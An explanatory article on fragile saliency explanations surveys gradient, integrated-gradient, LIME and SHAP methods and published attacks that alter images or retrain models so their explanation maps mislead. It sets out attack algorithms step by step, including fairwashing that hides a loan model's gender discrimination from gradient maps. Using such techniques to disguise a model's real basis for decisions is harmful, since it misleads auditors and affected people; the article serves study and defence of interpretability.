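# Fragile saliency explanations: from image classifiers to text, graphs and language models

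## Saliency maps and what it means for one to be fragile

A saliency map is a list of scores, one for each part of a machine-learning model's input, showing how much that part mattered to the model's prediction. A photograph gets one score per pixel, usually displayed as a heat map over the picture, and a sentence gets one score per word. Researchers also call a saliency map an attribution, feature importance or an explanation map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, ranks such scores among the main ways people now deal with complex predictive models.

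An explanation is fragile if a small change to the input substantially changes the explanation while the prediction stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced the idea and gave a medical example of why it matters. Suppose a model classifies a pathology image as malignant and the saliency map highlights one region of the tissue. A doctor may examine that region first, or take the biopsy there. If a second image looks the same to the eye and is also classified as malignant, but its map highlights a different region, the doctor can no longer rely on the map to decide where to look. Ghorbani and colleagues worked with images because most explanation methods of the time were designed for them, but they suspected that the problem was broader.

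### Image classifiers, class scores and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue) and returns one number, called a class score, for each category. The category with the highest score is the prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented the first saliency maps of large image classifiers. The network it used had been trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, so it returned 1,000 scores per picture.

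A final step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Saliency methods mostly work on the score from before this step. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen, so a map of the probability would mix evidence about dogs with evidence about the other classes.

An image classifier computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same picture always yields the same scores.

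Because the whole chain is arithmetic of this kind, a computer can calculate how fast a class score would rise or fall if one pixel became slightly brighter. The input gradient is the list of these rates, one per input number. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, also used in training to adjust the weights) produces all of them.

Simonyan and colleagues justified reading the gradient as importance by starting from a linear model, where the score is S(x) = w·x + b and the size of each weight in w measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given picture, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A large entry in the gradient therefore marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. The approximation holds only near that picture, and it does not show how quickly the gradient changes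 as one moves away.

The early maps contained real information. Simonyan and colleagues used them with colour-based segmentation to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest, although their network had learned only from image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the localisation task.

### What people use the maps for

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argued that the purpose of an explanation depends on how good the model is. When the model is much weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good as people, they help users decide how far to trust it. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, they might help people learn from it.

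Saliency explanations have had their clearest successes in finding model failures. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes parts of an input at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results around that one prediction. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes its use on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christian" and "Atheism" with 92.4% accuracy on test data. The word scores revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not: the classifier relied on a quirk of the collection that would not carry over to other texts on the same subjects.

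Saliency maps can also be shown to people who did not build the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests showing a doctor the part of a scan behind a recommendation. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) mentions a bank that explains a refused loan, as evidence that the decision did not rest on an illegal ground. Stability matters more in these settings because a patient or loan applicant, unlike a developer, mostly cannot investigate an odd map further.

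### How the methods compute a score

The plain gradient method takes the size of each entry of the input gradient. For input part i and class score S,

score_i = |∂S/∂x_i|

Gradient × input multiplies the same rate by the value of the input:

score_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

For a linear model, this gives the exact contribution of each part, leaving aside the constant b. For other models it can fail badly, and Sundararajan and colleagues gave a one-variable example. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the output is 1, all of it due to x, but the gradient is zero, so both formulas above assign x no importance, a problem called saturation.

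Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The baseline represents the absence of information; for photographs it is often a black image. In the example, with baseline 0, the first half of the line from 0 to 2 lies on the slope and the second half on the flat part. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

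Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the variables still depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each variable ½. From (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are valid, since each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline.

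Five other methods recur in the research on fragility:

- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts with the class score at the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. The total stays constant on the way down to the pixels.
- **Grad-CAM** works on the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part, which yields a map of only 14 × 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used.
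- **LIME**, as above, fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input.
- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A part's score is the average change in the output when that part joins the others, taken over every order in which the parts could join; programs usually estimate this by sampling.
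- **Attention weights** are numbers that a transformer, the design behind modern language models, computes in order to set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. Some people use them directly as importance scores, although quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the model's outputs, whereas the gradient methods need access to its insides.

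Because so many definitions are in use, different methods often produce conflicting maps of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Fragility is a separate problem, which concerns one method applied with the same settings to two nearly identical inputs.

### Small changes that alter the label

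Fragile explanations are related to an earlier finding that a network's predictions can be fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a wrong label for a picture x and searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier output that label for x + r, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded on every picture they tried, usually with changes that people could hardly see, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. In one set, a network labelled altered versions of quite different photographs "ostrich".

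Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with so much noise that people could barely read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and we can learn little about the worst case by testing with random noise.

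*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples and a convention for measuring changes to an image, the perturbation budget ε. No pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, and discard anything finer, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one level.

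The explanation is a piece of arithmetic. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m. Push each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the output grows by ε·m·n. The budget per pixel stays the same however large the picture is, while the effect grows with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so with ε = 0.007 the output moves by more than 1,000 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are linear enough for the same trick to work, and their fast gradient sign method applies it in one step:

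change = ε · sign(gradient of the training error with respect to the input)

With ε = 0.007, roughly one brightness level, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known network, gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a much larger ε of 0.25, a stronger type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on both clean and altered images reduced this to 17.9%. Digits remain legible at ε = 0.25, but the change is easy to see. A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of data it applies to.

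Researchers still study the effect, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The two earlier papers matter to the history of saliency maps because they provided a limit on the size of the change, a search that follows gradients, and the practice of considering the worst change instead of a typical one.

### Four conditions for a fragile explanation

Ghorbani and colleagues turned the toolkit on the map. Their definition has four conditions.

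1. **The input change is small.** It stays within a perturbation budget. For images they used the per-pixel limit ε, with values up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.
2. **The prediction stays the same.**
3. **The explanation changes substantially.**
4. **The model stays fixed.** The same network, with the same weights, produces both maps.

An explanation attack searches for an input change that meets all four conditions. Write I(x) for the map of input x, δ for the change, and D for a measure of how much two maps differ. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes D(I(x), I(x + δ)) while changing no entry of x by more than ε and keeping the predicted label the same. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's gradients to find δ, while in a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to outputs and explanations.

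The change to the input must be small, or the result would be trivial, because different pictures ought to have different maps. The prediction must also stay the same. Otherwise the attack might be an ordinary adversarial example, and a model that has switched from "dog" to "ostrich" should have a new explanation.

Two of the conditions are open to interpretation. "Same prediction" can mean the same label, as it does for Ghorbani and colleagues, in which case the model's confidence may change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, required all the network's outputs to remain approximately constant. This stricter condition gives stronger evidence, since a change in the map can't then be attributed to a drop in the model's confidence. "Changes substantially" has no agreed threshold. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes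 any large change, while a targeted attack has to make the map resemble a picture that the attacker chose in advance.

The definition does not require an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that small systematic changes could also come from measurement bias, for instance in the instrument that took the picture. An attack shows that a damaging change exists within the budget, but not how often such changes arise by accident. The label-changing experiments with noise give reason not to assume that accidental changes do damage about as often as attacks do.

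### Changing the model instead of the input

Other work alters the model, rather than the input, until its explanations mislead. Anders and colleagues call this fairwashing and illustrate it with a simple loan model. The model has two inputs, gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so it discriminates heavily, and this is visible in the gradient map. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which in this example always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the gradient map falls from 90% to less than 0.1%, even though the model discriminates exactly as before.

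The trick generalises because real data occupy a thin slice of all possible inputs (most random arrangements of pixels don't look like anything), and training determines the model's behaviour only along that slice. Gradients also have components that point away from the slice, and whoever trains the model can set those almost at will. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data and whose gradient map comes close to any chosen target. The proof assumes that the slice has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Their work built on earlier experiments in which Heo and colleagues retrained networks to produce misleading maps with little loss of accuracy.

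Changing the input and changing the model can both deceive the person who looks at the map, but they require different attackers. An attacker who changes the input must be able to tamper with a picture or document before it reaches an unaltered model. To change the model, the attacker must own it or have access to its training. Retraining a model to produce misleading maps does not show that an ordinary model's maps are fragile, so these experiments are not evidence of fragility as defined by the four conditions.

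### Measuring how far a map has moved

Deciding whether an explanation has changed substantially takes a number, and researchers use several. Most first rescale each map so that its scores sum to one, because doubling every score leaves the relative importance of the parts as it was. Here is a map with five parts before and after a change to the input:

| Part | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
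|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.05 | 5 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.40 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.15 | 3 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. It equals 1 when the two orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The ranks here differ by 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences sum to 16. The formula 1 − 6 × 16 / (5 × (5² − 1)) gives a correlation of 0.2. Part B's fall from second place to last accounts for more than half of the sum.

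Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored parts that are still among the top k after the change. In the example, the top two parts were A and B before the change and C and A after it, so the top-2 intersection is 50%. The choice of k matters a lot in small maps. For the same pair of maps, the top-1 intersection is 0% and the top-3 intersection is 67%. The number of parts also matters, so the same percentage means different things for a short sentence and a photograph. Shuffling five parts at random would give an average top-2 intersection of 40%, so 50% is only slightly better than chance. In a picture of 50,000 pixels, random shuffling would keep only about 2% of the top 1,000 in the top 1,000.

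Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight-line relation. It also ranges from −1 to 1, and in the example it is 0.18. It gives more weight to a few very high scores than the rank correlation does. This can matter for images, where the order of thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels may shift without anyone noticing. Researchers have disputed since 2018 which of these numbers, if any, reflects a change that a person would care about.

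Structural similarity was designed for pictures. It slides a small window over two images and compares average brightness, contrast and pattern at each position, giving 1 for identical images. Unlike the other measures, it depends on where the scores lie, so it cannot be applied to a bare list of five parts. Dombrowski and colleagues used it, along with Pearson correlation and mean squared error, to compare both photographs and maps. High similarity between the altered and original photographs shows that the input change was small, and high similarity between the altered map and the attacker's target map shows that the attack succeeded. In an untargeted attack, the altered map is compared with the original map, and low similarity means success.

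## The first attacks on image saliency maps, 2017 to 2018

In October 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues posted what they believed were the first attacks on explanations. They published the final version of their paper in July 2019. By the summer of 2018, two other groups had also tested saliency maps. One measured how fast an explanation changes around a given input, and the other changed how numbers encode a picture. All three groups found unstable maps, but an explanation method that did well on one test could fail another.

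### Searching for a damaging change

To implement the definition of an explanation attack, Ghorbani and colleagues had to choose D, the measure of how much two maps differ. Top-k intersection is a count, so it stays constant until some pixel drops out of the top k, and then it jumps. An attacker therefore can't use it to tell whether to raise or lower a pixel's value, so they used quantities that change gradually instead.

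Let R(x)_i be the score of pixel i in the map of image x, rescaled so that all the scores sum to one, and let x′ be the altered image. The top-k attack uses

D = − Σ R(x′)_i, summed over the pixels i in B

where B is the set of the k highest-scored pixels in the original map. Raising D drains score from those pixels, and because the total is fixed, the score has to turn up elsewhere. The centre attack uses

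D = ‖C(x′) − C(x)‖, with C(x) = Σ R(x)_{i,j} · (i, j)

Here C is the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the centre of mass because viewers often look there.

*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) reprinted a version of the algorithm with one more objective, the sum of R(x′)_i over a region A that the attacker picks. This is a simple kind of targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses where saliency should be high but not its pattern within that region.

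A row of four pixels shows how the objectives differ. Suppose the scores are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which puts the centre of mass at position 1.6. If an attack changes them to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the centre moves to 3.4, and the pixel that had the highest score loses most of it. Both objectives capture this change. But if a map goes from 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 to 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, its top two pixels are entirely different while the centre of mass stays at 2.5.

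The search itself is the fast gradient sign method, repeated in small steps and aimed at the map instead of the training error:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of D with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign: x_new = x_old + α · sign(∇D).
3. Where a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
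4. Repeat this P times. Of all the images produced along the way, keep those with the original label and return the one with the largest D.

The program uses the label only at the end, when it discards the images that the network now classifies differently. The procedure also doesn't hold the network's confidence constant, so an altered image can keep its label even if the probability the network assigns to that label changes a lot.

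Chang and Lipson describe an attack on the explanation as moving the image along a decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another, without crossing it. An ordinary adversarial attack, which targets the label, moves the image across that boundary.

### Why the search needs a smoothed network

Step 2 is difficult with most image classifiers. D depends on the saliency map, which for the plain gradient method is a gradient, so the attacker has to know how fast that gradient changes. In a network built from ReLUs, the rate of change is zero almost everywhere. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so between the points where some ReLU switches on or off, the whole network is linear, its gradient is constant, and the gradient of D is zero.

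A tiny network with two inputs and the score S = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ outputs the larger input. At (0.55, 0.50) the score is 0.55 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the saliency map gives all the importance to x₁. At (0.50, 0.55) the score is still 0.55, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the map gives all the importance to x₂. An attacker who starts at the first point can't find this damaging change by following the map's slope, because a slight change to the inputs in any direction leaves the map at exactly (1, 0).

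Ghorbani and colleagues got around this by replacing each ReLU with a softplus during the search. The softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded version of the ReLU whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. The softplus version of the tiny network has the gradient (0.51, 0.49) at the first point. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ shifts some of the importance to x₂, which gives the attacker a direction to follow. Once x₂ exceeds x₁, the map of the original ReLU network flips as well.

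This substitution means that the attacker optimises against a network slightly different from the one under attack. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the images they found this way also worked against the original ReLU network. If anything, the mismatch should make the attack weaker than the best possible one, so their results probably understate the worst case. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023), which uses the top-k attack to test a defence, also points out that the search uses the softplus network's map. Its version of the attack returns the image that shares the fewest top-k pixels with the original image, instead of the one with the largest D.

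### What happened to the maps

The main experiment used SqueezeNet, a compact network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Ghorbani and colleagues drew 512 test photographs at random from those SqueezeNet classified correctly. Each attack ran for 300 steps of half a brightness level, with ε up to 8. A pixel that changes in the same direction at every step reaches a limit of 8 after 16 steps, so the attack uses most of the 300 steps to find a better combination of pixel changes within that limit.

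They attacked three explanation methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients (with 100 points between the baseline and the image) and DeepLIFT, a refinement of layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT runs the network on both a reference image and the actual one, then divides the score among units in proportion to how much each unit's activity differs between the two. They used the average colour of the dataset as the baseline for integrated gradients and the reference for DeepLIFT.

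As a comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. At ε = 8, a change of 3% of the brightness range, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. That is a large loss for such a small change, though a random shuffle of the ranking would have left far fewer, about 2%. The experiments on adversarial examples had found that random noise has little effect on a classifier's labels, but it has a much greater effect on the ranking of single pixels. Camera noise or image compression might therefore be enough to reorder the top pixels.

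Noise changed which small patches of the maps had high scores, but the highlighted area kept roughly the same shape and position. Someone using the map to see which object in a photograph mattered might not notice the change, but it would mislead anyone who drew conclusions from a few bright pixels.

The attacks did far more damage than noise. A budget of 2 brightness levels, less than 1% of the range, was enough to change the maps significantly. Ghorbani and colleagues found the top-k and centre attacks about equally strong when measured by rank correlation or top-1,000 intersection. The centre attack moved the centre of mass further, as expected, and produced the most dramatic-looking changes. They judged that the distance the centre of mass moved agreed best, of the three measures, with how different two maps look. They did not report a test with other viewers.

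Before the centre attack, one map of a monarch butterfly highlighted the insect. Afterwards, according to Chang and Lipson, the map for the label "monarch butterfly" highlighted some unimportant green leaves in the background. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues' 2017 workshop paper, the network labelled a photograph "hay" with 66.2% confidence before the attack and 99.6% after it, but the altered map no longer made sense as an explanation.

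The network's confidence rose from 66% to nearly 100%, so the change in the map can't be explained by the attack making the network less certain. But the rise also means that the network's output changed, even though the label did not. A sceptic could say that the network had a different basis for its answer on the second image, and that the map should therefore have changed. The "hay" photograph meets only the looser definition of a fragile explanation, under which the label must stay the same but the confidence can change.

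Integrated gradients was the most robust method on all three measures, against both random noise and the attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues did not isolate the reason. A plausible one is that the method averages the gradient over many points between the baseline and the image, so a sudden change in the gradient at the image affects only part of the average. Still, as with the other methods, fewer than 30% of its top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 under random noise.

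Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the attacks on 750 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, using a network they had trained to 73% accuracy. As on ImageNet, both attacks beat random noise, the centre attack moved the centre of mass furthest, and integrated gradients was the most robust method. Overall, though, the CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb.

They expected this difference because their analysis of how the gradient changes direction as the input moves implies more fragility for inputs with more dimensions, and an ImageNet picture has about fifty times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the two datasets were tested on different networks and the CIFAR-10 measurements counted the top 100 pixels out of 1,024. Randomly shuffling a saliency map would keep about 10% of those pixels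 in the top 100, compared with about 2% of the top 1,000 in an ImageNet picture, so this measure would favor the smaller images even if their saliency maps were equally fragile.

Ghorbani and colleagues advised caution with saliency maps, especially when a conclusion rests on a few individual pixels. But they did not conclude that fragility makes the maps meaningless, any more than adversarial examples make neural networks useless.

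### Attacking explanations that point to training examples

Some explanations do not score the parts of the input at all. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang had brought to neural networks earlier in 2017, explain a prediction by naming the training examples that did most to shape it. They estimate how the network's error on a test image would change if a given training image had counted slightly more during training. For a test image z and a training image z_i the estimate is

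I(z_i, z) = − ∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z_i)

where L is the error, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Roughly, a training image has a large influence if it pulls on the same weights as the test image. The training images with the highest influence serve as the explanation: the network calls this a sunflower because it learned from those sunflowers.

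Only the first factor, ∇L(z), depends on the test image. The other two stay the same whatever the attacker does to it, which makes influence functions easier to attack than saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues needed no series of 300 steps. They calculated how the combined influence of the three most influential training images varies with each pixel of the test image, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers it:

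δ = − ε · sign(gradient of the combined influence of the top three)

They tested this on Inception v3, a large pre-trained network whose last layer they had retrained on 1,000 flower pictures to distinguish roses from sunflowers. It reached 97.5% accuracy on pictures held back from training. Like Koh and Liang, they calculated influence using only the weights of that last layer. Across 200 test pictures, an attack with ε = 8 left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. The training images' influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise had a much smaller effect than it had on saliency maps. At ε = 10, it lowered the rank correlation to about 0.8 and generally left the most influential images in place.

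In one case the network classified a picture as a sunflower, and the influence function ranked training images of sunflowers and yellow petals as the most influential. After the attack the network was even more confident in that label, but the top-ranked images were now of pink and red roses. For one picture of a rose, the rank correlation between the old and new influence scores was −0.98, so the training images that had most supported the prediction now appeared to count most against it. The network's confidence fell only from 99.5% to 98.1%. Across the 200 pictures, the attack changed the confidence by less than 5% on average, even at the largest perturbation size.

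Because the confidence changed little, the influence results are harder to dismiss than the "hay" photograph. They also show that explanations other than heat maps can be fragile. An explanation made of familiar pictures looks more reliable than a heat map, but a single small step replaced most of the pictures. However, the experiment covers only one easy task with two categories, and it restricts the influence calculation to the last layer.

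### Measuring how fast an explanation changes

The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues require access to the network's gradients, so they do not apply directly to methods such as LIME and SHAP that only query the model. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a measure of robustness that works for any method that returns a list of scores. They gave two reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. First, an explanation of one prediction should remain roughly valid for nearby inputs. Second, to help people anticipate how the model will respond to a slightly different input, an explanation has to approximate the model throughout that neighbourhood.

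Their measure borrows from calculus the idea of a local Lipschitz constant, a ceiling on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let f(x) be the explanation of the prediction for x. Then the estimate at x is

L(x) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x. If moving the input by 0.1 can move the explanation by 0.5, the estimate is at least 5. A low value means that the explanation changes slowly everywhere in the neighbourhood. Because of the division, a moderate change in the explanation counts for a lot if a very small change in the input brought it about.

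No value of L separates fragile explanations from stable ones. For a linear model, the gradient map never changes, so its L is 0. Gradient × input changes with the input, and its L can be as large as the biggest weight even though nothing is wrong with the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used L only to compare methods. Such a comparison is fair only if the methods' scores are on a similar scale, since doubling all of a method's scores doubles its L.

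To find the worst nearby input, they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using the results so far and needs no gradients. They allowed 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. A limited search can miss the true maximum, so the estimates are lower bounds. LIME and SHAP had the least chance of high estimates because they were given fewer trials.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven explanation methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Small worst-case changes to the images significantly affected the explanations from all seven, most of all LIME's. They attribute LIME's result to the fact that it divides a picture into patches and scores whole patches, so a slight change in the picture can add or remove a large block from the explanation. LIME's random sampling of altered copies may also contribute, since two runs on the same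 image can give different explanations, and the stability measure magnifies any difference by dividing it by the small distance between the original and changed images. In general, methods that alter the input and observe the output were less stable than those that use gradients.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added random noise to an image of a digit. The probability of the predicted class hardly changed, but the explanations varied considerably. They varied dramatically for LIME and for occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score drops.

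The instability depends on the model as well as the method. On synthetic data with two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring points when the model was a linear classifier, but quite different ones when it was a small neural network. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that models should be designed so that their explanations are stable, understandable and faithful to what the model computes. They also observed that methods which score raw inputs become less robust as the number of inputs grows, which fits the difference Ghorbani and colleagues saw between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

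The Lipschitz estimate took too much computation to run more than a few trials on full-sized photographs. In the published example, a ResNet (a widely used type of deep network) classified a photograph of a dog as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. The altered photograph looked the same and received the same label with probability 0.7307, but the gradient maps for the two photographs were very different.

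The objection that the "hay" example leaves open does not apply to this photograph. The probability of the predicted class changed by one part in ten thousand, so a change in the network's confidence cannot explain the new map. The search also found the altered photograph without following any gradient of the map. Two hundred trials can explore only a minute part of a space with 150,528 dimensions, so the search would probably have failed if damaging changes were extremely rare, although a single published example cannot establish how common they are.

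### Adding the same amount to every image

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed the input in a way that cannot affect the network's computation and checked whether the saliency map changed anyway.

A classifier for handwritten digits can receive its pictures with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. The second encoding is the first with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and it carries exactly the same information. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on the first encoding and then adapted a copy of it to the second by adjusting one set of numbers, the biases of the first layer. A unit in that layer computes z = w·x + b. If every input shifts by a constant m, replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift:

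w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

From there on, the two networks have the same weights, internal activity and outputs for every digit, and the same accuracy (98.3%). Their gradients with respect to the input are also equal. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable saliency method should therefore produce the same map for both, a requirement they called input invariance.

The plain gradient passes because it is necessarily the same in both encodings. Gradient × input fails because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which depends on the encoding. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at a white pixel in a pen stroke and 0.2 at a black pixel in the background. In the first encoding, the scores are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the stroke and 0.2 × 0 = 0 for the background. In the second, they are 0.5 × 0 = 0 and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. Now only the background pixel has a nonzero score, although the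 network treats the digit exactly as before.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline. A black-image baseline shifts with the data, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same, and so does the map. If the baseline is zero at every pixel, the map changes. This is arguably not a malfunction, since zero stands for black in the first encoding and white in the second, and comparing an image with white ought to give a different answer from comparing it with black. It is still a danger in practice, because someone who leaves the baseline at zero may not realise that changing the encoding changes which image the baseline represents.

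Kindermans and colleagues then added patterns in place of a uniform shift, first an image of checkered boxes and then a hand-drawn cat. The network's biases can cancel a pattern just as easily, provided it is the same for every picture. To make the cat appear in the explanation of a particular digit x, they worked backwards from the formula for gradient × input. If s is the map they want, the shift has to be

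m = s / (∂S/∂x) − x

because then (x + m) · ∂S/∂x = s. They capped the shift at 0.3 in either direction, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, so that the digit stayed visible. The results for the methods that divide the score among the pixels were as follows:

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered boxes | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
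| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changes | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map | Same map |

A black baseline has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot offset a pattern that shifts pixels by varying amounts. PatternAttribution, which some of the same researchers had developed, derives its reference point from the variation in the training data, which doesn't change when a constant is added to all the data. Averaging the maps of several noisy copies of an image did not help, because the average has whatever sensitivity the underlying method has.

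Unlike an explanation attack, the constant-shift test does not meet two of the conditions that define a fragile explanation. The model does not stay fixed, because the biases of its first layer change to compensate for the shift. The change to the input is also large. The uniform shift spans the whole range from black to white, and the cat image spans up to 30% of that range, ten times the share that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. An attacker who can alter only one picture, and not the network, cannot make these changes. However, the test guarantees that the reasons for the network's prediction have not changed, because every number computed after the first layer adds its biases is the same as before.

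Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other. The plain gradient passes the constant-shift test, yet Ghorbani and colleagues disrupted it more easily than integrated gradients, which can fail that test. Normalising the data before computing the map, for example by subtracting the average image, would have undone the shifts that Kindermans and colleagues tried, but it does not protect against a change to a single image.

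Kindermans and colleagues also pointed out that anyone who saw a cat in the explanation of a digit would know something was wrong. They doubted that people would catch a similar manipulation in a model for language or sound, where nobody can check an explanation at a glance.

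## Maps forced to a chosen picture, and the curvature explanation, 2017 to 2019

Kindermans and colleagues had to adjust both the network and the picture to make a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues got a similar result by altering a single photograph without changing the network. In one example, the altered photograph's saliency map is a legible line of text stating that the explanation was manipulated. They also proved a theorem relating such changes to the curvature of the network's function, an idea that Ghorbani and colleagues had begun to develop in 2017.

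### Matching a target map

The attack starts from two photographs. One supplies the target map t, and the attacker alters the other, x, until its own map looks like t. In a published example, a photograph of a dog ends up with the map of a photograph of a cat. The attacker searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

loss = ‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖y(x′) − y(x)‖²

where h is the saliency map and y is the network's full list of outputs. The map term shrinks as the new map approaches the target. The output term shrinks as the outputs return to their original values, and the number γ sets the balance between the two. The search of Ghorbani and colleagues looked at the label only at the end. Here the output term influences every step.

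Like the earlier attacks, the search follows gradients in small steps. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 500 steps for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods. They too replaced each ReLU with a softplus during the search, but used an adjustable version:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

A small β gives a gentle bend, which approaches the ReLU's sharp corner as β grows. For most methods they raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which worked slightly better than a fixed value. They then tested the finished picture on the original ReLU network.

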